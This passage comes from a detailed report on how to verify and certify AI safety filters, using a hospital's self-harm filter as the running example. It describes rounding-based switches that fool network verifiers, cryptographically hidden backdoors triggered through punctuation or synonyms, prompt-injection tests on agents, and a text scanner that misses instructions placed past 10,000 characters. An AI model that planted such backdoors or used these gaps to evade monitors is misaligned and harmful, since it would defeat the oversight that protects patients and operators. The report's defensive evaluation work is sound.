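Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find inputs that violated properties a verifier had declared proved. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with an added neuron that computes a sum like the one above and switches the network to wrong labels depending on how the result is rounded. One of these networks classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another,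 running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% correctly when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten, because the software added the numbers in a different order.

The team then ran ten verifier configurations on these networks. None detected the switch that depended on precision. All ten detected the easiest of the three switches that depended on order, and six missed the second. None detected the hardest, but that switch never activated in any environment the team tried. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the deployed network would still round.

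Somebody has to build such a switch deliberately. In an honestly trained filter, rounding usually moves a score only slightly, which matters for messages close to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.62, the hospital could allow for this by asking for a proof that scores stay above 0.63, but that margin would not stop a switch. Szász and colleagues have no complete solution, but they expect sound verification to require strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed precision and order of operations. A proof about a network should therefore name the hardware, software libraries, number format and batch size it covers.

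### Planting faults in a filter

When a tool only runs tests, there is no proof to recheck. Instead, the hospital can break copies of its filter on purpose and see whether the tool notices. Software engineers judge their test suites in much the same way and call it mutation testing. Useful faults for the hospital's filter would include:

- a threshold of 0.92 instead of 0.62;
- a classifier that reads only the first 500 words of an exchange;
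- a check on patients' messages but not on the assistant's answers;
- a rule that lets through anything containing a certain phrase.

If testers plant 40 faults, each in a separate copy of the filter, and the tool finds 34, it has detected 85% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 94%. The testers should also include copies without faults, because a tool that reported a fault in every copy would find all 40. The tool's vendor should not know which copies have faults.

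The size of a fault matters, as it did for the bugs Zhou and colleagues planted. Suppose the testers alter three copies of the filter to let through an extra 10%, 1% and 0.1% of harmful messages respectively, chosen at random. A test with 300 harmful messages will almost certainly include one affected by the largest fault, but the chance is 95% for the 1% fault and only 26% for the smallest. If the tool detects the faults much less often than this, its grader may be overlooking failures. Even a good score doesn't show that the tool would detect faults the testers didn't think to plant.

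Testers should also run the tool several times on the same filter. Many tools use language models to write attacks or grade answers, so the results can vary. Suppose five runs on the same 1,000 harmful exchanges give 11, 12, 14, 15 and 16 misses. Under the hospital's claim, a run passes if it has at most 12 misses. A vendor could publish one of the two passing runs, so it should commit in advance to the run or average that will count. With this much variation, a drop from 15 misses to 12 after an update would not show that the filter had improved.

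Stable results can still be wrong. In repeated runs with different random seeds, α,β-CROWN gave the same false proofs every time.

### Comparing the grader with people

When testers know that a message is harmful, they can check the filter's log to see whether it was blocked. Tests of a whole system are harder to score, because the answer might be a refusal, a vague deflection or real instructions. Reading thousands of answers takes people a long time, so developers often use a language model to grade them.

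In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models grade the same answers using the same written instructions. The models labeled each answer as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. One set contained answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B to 900 jailbreak prompts. Results from five of the graders show how much the labels differed.

| Grader | Share of the 900 answers labeled as compliance |
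|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.9% |

A tester using Llama as the grader would have reported no successful attacks in 900 attempts and, by the 3/n rule, an upper limit of 0.33% on the success rate. With Claude Opus 5 grading the same answers, the success rate would have been 19.9%. Llama agreed with Gemini, the study's reference grader, on 78% of the answers, only about six percentage points more than a grader that labeled every answer a refusal.

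The likely cause is that many jailbreaks ask for harmful instructions inside a story or a historical account. The grading instructions listed fiction and disclaimers as signs of evasion, although they also told graders to put substance before form. The smaller models seem to have followed the surface signs. In a second set of answers, Gemini labeled 26 fictional answers as compliant. Llama labeled none of those 26 as compliant, while gpt-oss-20b labeled all of them as compliant. Asking the three small graders three times and taking a majority vote changed their compliance counts by at most three answers. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often a grader used each label, which takes no extra work and would have exposed the problem immediately.

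Gemini, the reference grader, also found less compliance than people did. Four people labeled samples from both sets blind, and their labels put compliance at an estimated 27.1% in the first set and 28.2% in the second, compared with Gemini's 16.5% and 14.9%. Even if all of Gemini's compliant labels were correct, it recognized only about 61% of compliant answers in the first set and 53% in the second. These estimates are rough because they come from 99 and 89 answers and the people had two extra categories to choose from.

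Other comparisons of graders with human labelers found very different error rates. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared its grader with 600 human labels. The grader missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept audio, found the opposite pattern in 500 answers. Its grader missed only three of 186 unsafe answers (1.6%) but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones (13.7%). (The paper reports the miss rate as 3/500, which includes safe answers in the denominator.) The people who labeled these answers could not see which model had written them, which defense was active or what the grader had decided. Seeing the grader's verdict first might have influenced their labels.

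The hospital cannot apply any of these rates to answers about self-harm. It needs its own set of answers labeled by people, including many that are harmful.

### Correcting the miss rate for grader error

Let s be the share of real misses that the grader recognizes, and f the share of correctly handled items that it wrongly counts as misses. If the filter's true miss rate is p, the test will on average show:

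> observed miss rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)

If people review every miss the grader reports and discard the mistakes, f is effectively 0 and the observed rate is s · p. After a clean run of n items, the 3/n limit applies to s · p, so the limit on the true rate is:

> p ≈ 3 / (s · n)

If the grader recognizes only 60% of real misses, a clean run of 3,000 supports a limit of 0.1% / 0.6, or about 0.17%.

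| Share of real misses recognized | Limit after a clean run of 3,000 | Clean items needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 76.4%, as in the study by Timm and colleagues | 0.13% | About 3,900 |
| 60% | 0.17% | 5,000 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 30,000 |
| 0% | None | No number is enough |

The value of s is an estimate. If testers showed the grader 50 known misses and it recognized 30, the true share could be as low as 45%. To keep 95% confidence overall, the testers can allow a 2.5% chance of error for s and 2.5% for the clean run. The limit then rises to about 0.27%.

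If nobody reviews the reported misses, f matters as well. Rearranging the first formula gives:

> p = (observed miss rate − f) / (s − f)

With the error rates of Timm and colleagues' grader, a filter that missed nothing would appear to miss 2.3%, already above the hospital's limit. If the measured miss rate were 5%, the estimated true rate would be (5 − 2.3) / (76.4 − 2.3), or 3.6%.

Reviewers can remove false reports easily because there are few of them to read. Overlooked misses are scattered among thousands of items that the grader marked as correct, so testers usually have to estimate s on a separate set that contains many misses, such as harmful answers collected from an unprotected model. But answers that get past a filter may be better disguised than these, in which case the estimate of s will be too high and the corrected limit too low. The results for fictional answers suggest measuring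 s separately for each style of attack.

### Backdoors that no input-output test can find

One of the planted faults was a rule that lets through any message containing a certain phrase. A malicious trainer could build something similar into a filter and make it practically impossible to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can then secretly sell advice on which trivial details to change, such as the last digits of the requested amount, to get a loan approved.

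The method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. Roughly, the altered classifier checks whether small details of the input form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the result the key holder wants; otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. In a text filter, the key holder might hide the signature in punctuation, spacing and choice of synonyms.

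A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ, and cryptographers believe this is infeasible. A tool that sees only inputs and outputs will therefore give the backdoored filter the same report as the clean one. Running more tests does not help, because even if the backdoor needed only a random 64-bit password, a billion different guesses would have about one chance in 18 billion of finding it. Real signatures are longer, and seeing a few signed messages does not let anyone forge new signatures.

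Patients will not write a valid signature by accident, so the backdoor does not invalidate an estimate of the miss rate on ordinary traffic. But the hospital's 10% limit on successful attacks would have to exclude attacks by the key holder and by anyone who buys signed messages from them.

Access to the filter's internal numbers helps only in some cases. For two fairly simple training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can hide a backdoor even from someone who has the full model and its training data. The trainer follows the prescribed procedure but plants the backdoor through its choice of the supposedly random starting numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and they do not cover transformers.

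The result also limits what proof tools can do. If a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers but allowed such a backdoor, a trainer could make a classifier that looked the same as an honest one but could be fooled by a small change to any input. A fast, sound verifier could not prove the honest classifier robust either, because that proof would distinguish it from the backdoored one.

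*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a weaker attacker, who plants the backdoor only through the labels in the training data, cannot hide it as well. If those labels can teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender can use the same training procedure to learn the rule. The defender needs full access to the model and as many labeled examples as the attacker used, so a tool with access only to inputs and outputs cannot use this defense. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction. The result does not cover a trainer who tampers with the weights or starting values.

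Goldwasser and colleagues consider several defenses that do not require finding the backdoor.

- The trainer can prove that it followed the agreed procedure with random numbers it did not choose. This costs far more than ordinary training and does not work well if the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise.
- The customer can train the model further, but the signature backdoor can survive this.
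- The customer can add random noise to inputs, which works only if they know roughly how much the backdoor changes an input.

In practice, the hospital would have to rely largely on knowing who trained the filter and who could alter it afterward.

### Showing which filter is running

A filter may change between testing and use. The simplest way to detect this is with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing a single character in the file gives a different hash. Testers can record a hash for each component that affects a verdict, including the model's weights, prompt, written rules, threshold and connecting code. The hospital can then compare these with the hashes of the files it installs. If the filter runs on a vendor's servers, the hospital cannot see the files and may have only a version name to check.

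A matching hash also does not show that the operator used that file to check a particular message. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for AI agents that run on someone else's computers. It cites cases in which developers posed as their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. The paper's system can combine several kinds of evidence, which also apply to filters.

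| Evidence | How it works | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded hashes | The customer compares the installed files with the tested ones. | That the operator runs those files |
| Attestation by secure hardware | A protected part of the processor identifies the program it has loaded and signs a statement. | The chip's maker and the chip's resistance to tampering |
| Cryptographic proof of execution | The operator supplies a proof that the stated program produced this output from this input. | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof |
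| Notarized transcript | A notary helps to authenticate an encrypted exchange with a provider's server. | The notary, and that the provider runs the model it names |

Grigor and colleagues found notarized transcripts the most practical choice for models that customers reach through a provider's interface with a secret access key. The overhead was typically less than three times that of a direct call and depends on the length of the exchange rather than the size of the model. Secure hardware or a cryptographic proof would be better for a filter on the hospital's own machines, because either can verify the filter's calculation.

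The operator can still withhold or delay results, or show only the favorable ones. It might also skip the filter for some messages and produce no evidence about them. The hospital could prevent this by having a separate system deliver the assistant's answers and reject any that lack valid evidence that the filter approved them.

All of this evidence is about which program ran, so a filter that misses 30% of harmful messages or has a backdoor can still produce a valid attestation.

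### Changes that should void a certification

Earlier results may no longer apply after a change to the filter or its surroundings. How much the hospital has to retest depends on the change.

| Change | Results that no longer hold | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's weights or prompt | Error rates, attack results and proofs about the classifier | All of it |
| The threshold | Error rates, attack results and proofs that use the old threshold | Recalculate error rates from saved scores, then repeat the attacks and proofs |
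| A written rule | Proofs about the rules, and possibly error rates | Run the solver again and test for new misses and false alarms |
| The assistant's model or instructions | Error rates on its answers, and attack results | Test new exchanges and repeat the attacks |
| Hardware, number format, libraries or batch size | Proofs about the network | Verify it for the new environment and compare scores on saved messages |
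| A new language, group of patients or service | Error rates | Draw and label a new sample |
| The labeling guide | Both error rates | Relabel the test items |
| A newly published attack | The limit on successful attacks | Test the filter against that attack |
| A bug in the verifier or an error in the grader | Every result that depended on it | Run the repaired tool again |

The last row applies even if the filter has not changed. When the developers fixed the average-pooling bug, anyone who had used the old library to verify a network with an average-pooling layer had reason to repeat the verification. The hospital's claim also covers only traffic from January to June, so the error rates need to be estimated again from a new sample in July, even if nothing else has changed.

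A vendor may change a hosted filter without telling anyone. To detect this, the hospital could send the same few hundred messages every day and compare the scores. A difference too large to be rounding error would be a reason to suspend the certification and ask the vendor what had changed. Matching scores are weaker evidence that the filter is unchanged, since an update might not affect those messages, or the vendor might recognize them.

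Strict certification rules can conflict with quick repairs. If someone publishes a working attack, the hospital should update its filter at once, even though the new version has no certification. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates its models every 24 hours, so a certification of one exact version would last a day. A certifier could instead approve the update process and set limits that each new version must meet before release. The hospital would then need new test items for each version.

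## Who may certify, and what the law requires

The hospital could receive a certificate from the filter's vendor, from a firm the vendor hired, or from an accredited certification body. When a vendor certifies its own filter, the company that profits from the sale decides whether the filter passed. When the vendor hires a firm, outsiders do the assessment, but the vendor usually chooses them and agrees with them on what to examine. An accredited certification body checks the vendor against a published standard, and a separate accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial.

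Suppose the certificate repeats the claim that the filter misses at most 2% of harmful exchanges. Unless the standard is public, the hospital can't find out what counted as a miss. The assessor must be competent enough to notice that the 3,000 test items came from only 60 templates, and must have enough access to see any test runs the vendor left out of its report. An assessor who hopes for more work from the vendor has a reason to overlook both problems. Accreditation gives the hospital a body to complain to, and liability gives the assessor a reason to be careful. Somebody also needs the power to withdraw the certificate, or the vendor may go on displaying it after replacing the filter.

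Accreditation covers only the certifier's ability to apply a particular standard, which may have little to do with how well a filter works.

### What existing schemes examine

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers matters such as how an organization assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its own work. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that accredited bodies can certify companies against the standard, but that it concerns the management system, not an agent's behavior. The standard sets no maximum miss rate and companies choose their own objectives, so a vendor that tolerates 2% misses and one that tolerates 20% could both qualify.

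AIUC-1 comes closer to testing a filter. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 requirements for agent vendors. Some concern threats that filters are meant to stop, such as prompt injection and unauthorized actions. An outside auditor collects evidence and writes the report, but AIUC does the technical testing itself and repeats it every quarter between annual audits. The certification company BSI, which carries out such audits, describes its part as assessing governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

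According to a summary by LatticeFlow AI, a company with its own AI assessment products, qualified third parties must test for harmful outputs at least every three months. This requirement doesn't set a maximum miss rate, and Zeltser's review doesn't mention one either. A hospital that wants a limit should therefore ask for the number of test items and misses behind the certificate.

A buyer should also ask which product the certificate covers. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, and with which tools and data. Documents alone can satisfy some requirements that call for judgment. He advises buyers to find out which model versions the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

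Some standards set a numerical threshold. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from China's State Administration for Market Regulation, requires at least 90% of a sample of a model's output to be free of 31 listed risks. The threshold applies to output before filtering. A model with a listed risk in 10% of its raw answers would therefore meet the requirement however well the filter worked. A filter that missed 2% of those answers would let through harmful answers amounting to 0.2% of all output, and one that missed half would let through 5%.

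### How much an auditor can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. A higher level means outsiders can be more confident in the auditor's conclusion, not that the company's systems are safer. For example, an auditor could establish with very high assurance that a filter works badly.

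| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the audit may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system through its programming interface, with safety classifiers on or off, and some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months or longer | Some of the system's internals, samples of test logs, incident records, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
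| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, with continuous monitoring and authority to look anywhere | Tampering with the monitoring itself, and collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, with unannounced inspections by independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

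The costs are loose estimates, which Brundage and colleagues describe as very uncertain.

Moving from level 1 to level 2 makes a large difference for a safety filter. At level 1, auditors can compare a system's behavior with and without its classifiers, but they largely accept the company's statements without checking them. They would typically conclude that they found no evidence of a certain danger in three weeks of testing. At level 2, they rerun a sample of the company's own tests, which could expose a vendor that had published only the best of five runs. They also use statistical signatures to check that customers are getting the model the auditors examined.

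Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Level 3 requires cryptographic records of computing use, so that a company cannot hide a large training run, and software that detects undisclosed changes to a model. It also requires several accredited auditors who can commit to the work for years.

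Level 4 has to work even if a well-funded company is trying to deceive its auditors. The auditors would need hardware that can prove which program it is running, and they would take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Governments would probably need to be involved too, partly for access to national security information. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

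Brundage and colleagues apply the levels to whole companies because they think testing one component in isolation can lead to wrong conclusions about overall risk. For example, a well-tested filter doesn't reduce the risk from a model that employees use without it. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

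### What the laws cover

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California followed in September with two laws about the auditors. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires an assessment of high-risk AI systems. None of these laws sets a maximum miss rate for a safety filter.

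| Law | Who has duties | Main date | Does it reach a safety filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Annual audits from January 1, 2028 | Only as one of a developer's measures against catastrophic risk |
| California SB 813 | A state agency, and auditors who seek its designation | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Designated auditors may assess one, but nobody has to hire them |
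| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits | Registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 | Only if the filter is necessary for compliance with state law |
| EU AI Act, conformity assessment | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system | Usually only as part of a high-risk system |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require that they stay on its premises and restrict note-taking.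 The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The Act doesn't require a developer to promise that its classifiers will block any particular share of harmful requests. If a developer's framework did promise that a classifier would block 95% of requests for help with biological weapons, the auditor would have a reason to check that figure, and a false figure might violate the Act's ban on materially misleading statements. The Act doesn't apply to the hospital, which trains no frontier model. It also doesn't treat individual cases of self-harm as a catastrophic risk, which it defines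 as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

California's SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) creates an official status for auditors, called "independent verification organization". A state agency must write the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance over a conflict of interest or a misrepresentation in an audit report. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. Designation does not mean the state endorses any AI system the organization has assessed.

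The law defines AI broadly enough that a guardrail classifier would probably count, so a designated organization could assess the hospital's filter. If a patient's family later sued, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law would be relevant evidence, but it would not decide the case.

AB 1405 regulates a "covered AI audit", which the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines as an audit of controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. This would include an audit of a filter that state law required, but not a test that the hospital orders for its own reasons. Auditors who register must tell the state which standards they use and what supports any claims about the accuracy of their methods. Their reports must also list anything in scope that they did not assess and any material gaps in their access. Licensed accountants can satisfy some of these duties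 by following their own profession's rules.

Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry after giving notice and a chance to respond. Registration mainly requires disclosure, and the law states that registration is not an endorsement.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to complete a conformity assessment before putting them on the market. The assessment covers requirements such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the assessment alone, so the result is closer to a vendor's own statement than to accredited certification. An outside "notified body" takes part in assessing some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside review, including many medical devices.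 Providers must declare how accurate their systems are, but the Act sets no numerical minimum.

The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to the dates in the table. If the hospital's assistant counted as a medical device that needs outside review, the notified body would assess the assistant and its filter together. An assistant that only gives general information might not be high-risk, and would then not need a conformity assessment.

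Developers of general-purpose models can also sign an EU code of practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories agree to assign responsibility for safety, report serious incidents to regulators, and keep risk-management records for at least ten years. Like the Illinois audits, these commitments concern how developers manage risk.

### The accessiBe case

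Regulators can also use general consumer protection law against companies that make unsupported claims about automated tools. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint against accessiBe, which makes the website plug-in accessWidget. The company claimed the plug-in could make any website comply with WCAG, public guidelines for making websites usable by people with disabilities. The law firm Fredrikson quotes an advertisement that promised compliance "in 48 hours for only $490 per year". According to the complaint, the plug-in sometimes failed on basic elements such as menus, headings and tables. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had made articles and reviews look like independent opinions and had not disclosed its connections to the reviewers.

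accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million under a settlement that became final in April 2025. The order bars it from claiming that its automated products can make any website compliant, or keep it compliant, unless it has evidence. No court ruled on the allegations, and the order does not bind other companies.

Still, the case shows how the FTC might treat a vendor that advertises "our certified filter blocks all self-harm content". In its complaint, the FTC called accessiBe's claims "false, misleading, or unsubstantiated", which implies a company can be at fault for a claim it cannot support, even if nobody has shown it to be false. The order's restriction on claims of continued compliance would matter for filters too, because a vendor may update a certified filter within weeks. And if a certifier had an undisclosed stake in the vendor, the certificate would resemble accessiBe's supposedly independent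 reviews.

The comparison is imperfect because the FTC could judge the plug-in against WCAG, a public standard. No equivalent standard exists for self-harm filters, so a regulator would find it harder to show that a claim such as "reliably blocks harmful content" is misleading.

### Who pays the certifier

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certified companies become eligible for. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to the credit rating business, where companies pay the agencies that grade their debt. Those fees helped push ratings too high before the 2008 crash.

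AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. The strength of that incentive depends on the amounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company earns $50,000 from a customer and would have to pay $1 million after a serious failure. It would lose money on average if the chance of failure were above 5%. But this calculation counts only losses that lead to insurance claims. It leaves out patients who are harmed but never make a claim, and patients whose harmless questions the filter blocks.

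The new state laws address some of these conflicts. Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 allow the audited company to pay its auditor but forbid fees that depend on the result. The Illinois law also bars either party from having a financial interest in the other. Under California's AB 1405, auditors may not evaluate a system or control that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the customer, so a company that built the hospital's filter could not conduct a covered audit of it. The auditor also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was employed by the customer in a significant role involving the same subject matter.

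An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result still depends on repeat business, because the customer can hire a more lenient firm next year. Zeltser reports that this kind of competition, with promises of "fast and easy" audits, has already threatened the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used report on service companies' controls in areas such as security.

Brundage and colleagues therefore propose standard contract terms that would keep companies from shopping around for a favorable auditor. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods when they move between auditing and industry. From level 3 upward, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor.

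They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. Its standards would need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could retest a random sample of certified safety filters on items that neither the vendor nor the auditor had seen, and investigate auditors whose certified filters often failed.

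## Swept AI and comparable products

Until an independent body retests certified filters, the hospital has to judge a verification company mainly by the evidence the company provides. Swept AI is one such company. Shane Emmons, its chief executive, and Amy Fox, its president, founded it in 2023, according to Emmons's speaker biography in Chipp's *Your AI is a Brilliant Intern*. He has a master's degree in computer science from the University of Michigan, where he also teaches. WomenTech Network's *Swept AI* puts the company's size at one to ten people. (Sweep, Sweep AI and the cleaning software Swept are unrelated.)

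In August 2025 Swept AI announced a $1.4 million pre-seed round led by M25, a Chicago venture firm. Ann Arbor SPARK's *Swept AI Raises $1.4M to Supervise the Next Generation of Autonomous Systems* (2025) reprints the press release, which lists the organization as an investor, so the article is not independent reporting. VCAonline (2025) carries nearly the same text. Fox's "math, not vibes" remark comes from this release.

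### What Swept AI claims

According to the release, the company "adversarially evaluates, verifies and certifies AI agents" before deployment and supervises them afterward. WomenTech Network's profile describes software that traces every prompt, response and code path, and alerts staff to jailbreaks and drift (gradual change in behavior). G2's *Swept Platform Reviews* adds that customers can monitor for hallucinations and audit decisions that involve several agents. Parse's *How AI describes Swept AI* (2026) mentions evidence for reviews and audits, and tests on the customer's own data.

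None of these descriptions claims a mathematical proof, and "verifies" could simply mean running tests. "Certifies" is also vague because the release does not list the requirements an agent must meet. It promises AI sellers only "a standard of trustworthiness that procurement teams can confidently buy". When a seller pays for that service, Swept AI is in the same position as any assessor hired by the company it assesses.

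It is also unclear how far the product acts as a safety filter. An alert helps hospital staff find a harmful answer, but the patient may already have read it. If the software can hold back answers until it has checked them, the hospital needs to know the software's miss rate and false alarm rate.

The table below lists the public evidence. "Not found" means that the item does not appear in the press release or in the company's profiles on G2, WomenTech Network, Parse and SaaS Browser. SaaS Browser is a software directory whose entries may be partly machine-written. Swept AI may have published the item elsewhere, such as on its own website.

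| Evidence | Status for Swept AI | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Stated claim | Published | It evaluates, verifies and certifies agents, but with no stated limit on failures. |
| Method | Claimed without detail | Adversarial tests, synthetic tests for different user roles, and live tracing |
| Test-set size | Not found | |
| Error rates | Not found | |
| Grader validation | Not found | |
| Planted-fault results | Not found | |
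| Outside replication | Not found | G2 showed no user reviews in May 2026. |
| Independence | Not found | The company serves both users and sellers of AI, and the release does not explain how it handles conflicts of interest. |

These gaps do not show that the product works badly. A company this small may never have written up its tests for the public, and it may give customers detailed reports privately. It also has good reason to keep its test items secret, because developers could train their agents on them. But it could publish the number of items, the number of misses and the accuracy of its grader without revealing the items themselves. Similar counts allowed readers to check AWS's 99% figure for its reasoning checks.

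Asking a chatbot about Swept AI is unlikely to provide the missing information. Parse, which tracks how AI systems describe brands, reported in August 2026 that 71% of the citations in those systems' answers about Swept AI came from the company's own website, swept.ai.

### Raucle, a vendor that claims proofs

Raucle makes open-source software that controls and records what agents do. The software was called raucle-detect until June 2026. Raucle's *Proofs, Not Statistics* criticizes security vendors for advertising "tested against 10,000 attacks" and offers proofs about agents' tool calls instead.

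1. The operator supplies the tool's schema, which lists the fields and values the tool accepts, and a policy that every call should obey.
2. An SMT solver, Z3, searches for a call that fits the schema but breaks the policy. The result is "proven", "refuted" with an example, or "undecided" if the solver runs out of time.
3. The operator issues the agent a signed token that cites the proof, limits the calls the agent may make, and expires after a set time.
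4. When the agent calls the tool, a gate checks the call against the token and allows or denies it.
5. The gate records its decision in a receipt that contains a hash of the previous one, so that an auditor can notice if someone has altered an earlier receipt.

In one of Raucle's examples, a payment tool accepts amounts up to 1,000,000, but the policy sets a limit of 100 and forbids payments to attacker@evil.example. The solver finds a counterexample, a payment of 1,000,000 to a different address. Lowering the schema's maximum to 100 would not make the policy provable, because the recipient field would still accept any text, including the forbidden address. Even if the schema excluded that address, the attacker could open another account. A list of permitted recipients would make the proof much more useful to the operator.

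In another example, an agent may query a database only through approved templates, and the tool checks that each template reads from permitted tables. One template looks up customers by "tenant", meaning the business they belong to, and leaves the tenant's number blank for the agent to fill in. The check shows that the query reads the customer table, but not that the agent fills in the right number. The agent could still fetch another business's customers unless a separate rule limits that number.

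Raucle describes the limits of its proofs unusually clearly. A receipt shows that someone authorized an action, "not that the action was wise or safe". The gate controls only calls that pass through it. By default, a receipt contains a hash of the call's details rather than the details themselves, so an auditor can recheck them only if the operator discloses them.

Raucle also proved three theorems about its design in Lean. One shows that any call the gate allows satisfies certain kinds of limits in the token, such as maximum amounts and lists of permitted values. Another links the solver's proof to the agent's calls, but it assumes that the solver component is sound. Ordinary tests cover the rest, including expiry dates and rules about how a value must begin. The Lean proofs therefore do not cover the rule in Raucle's introductory example, which limits an agent to customer numbers starting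 with "C-".

The company reports results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents. In 720 attempts on the banking tasks, the gate blocked every attacker-controlled tool call. If the attempts were independent, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 0.42% on the failure rate for similar attacks, but attempts on the same set of tasks probably aren't independent. Some attacks succeeded on other tasks, mostly by influencing what the agent wrote, which the gate does not check.

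In at least one case, Raucle appears to interfere little with ordinary work. With the model Kimi K2.6, it reduced the share of harmless tasks completed by 2.8 percentage points, while a rival defense that filters text reduced it by 34 points. Raucle ran these tests itself, and its paper was still under submission to a conference, but outsiders can repeat the tests because the code is public.

The same software includes a text scanner that the proofs do not cover. The scanner combines more than 180 patterns with a keyword score or an optional trained classifier, and Raucle's documentation gives no miss rate or false alarm rate for it. The documentation does show that the scanner checks only the first 10,000 characters of a prompt against its patterns, so the patterns miss any instruction placed after that point. It also shows that phrases such as "how do I", which an attacker can easily add,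 lower the keyword score. A buyer who sees "formally verified" on a product like this should therefore ask which component the proof covers. The hospital's main concern is what the assistant writes to patients, so a proof about tool calls would not support the 2% limit.

### Scorecards and agent passports

Some companies summarize their test results in a score. AI Agent Certify's *AI Agent Certification* offers to convert a customer's policies into tests, run them, and issue a result of "pass", "pass with warnings", "blocked" or "needs re-test". Its sample scorecard gives an AI insurance agent 92 out of 100 and a pass for respecting data boundaries.

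The same web page shows five results from a sample set of 128 tests on claims review. Two are critical failures. An instruction hidden in a customer's note caused one, and the other involved one customer's data in another's case. The results are illustrations rather than a client's results, and the company does not state that the scorecard summarizes those 128 tests. Still, they show how a score can mislead. If every test counted equally, two failures among 128 would lower an agent's score by only 1.6 points, even if either failure could expose private records.

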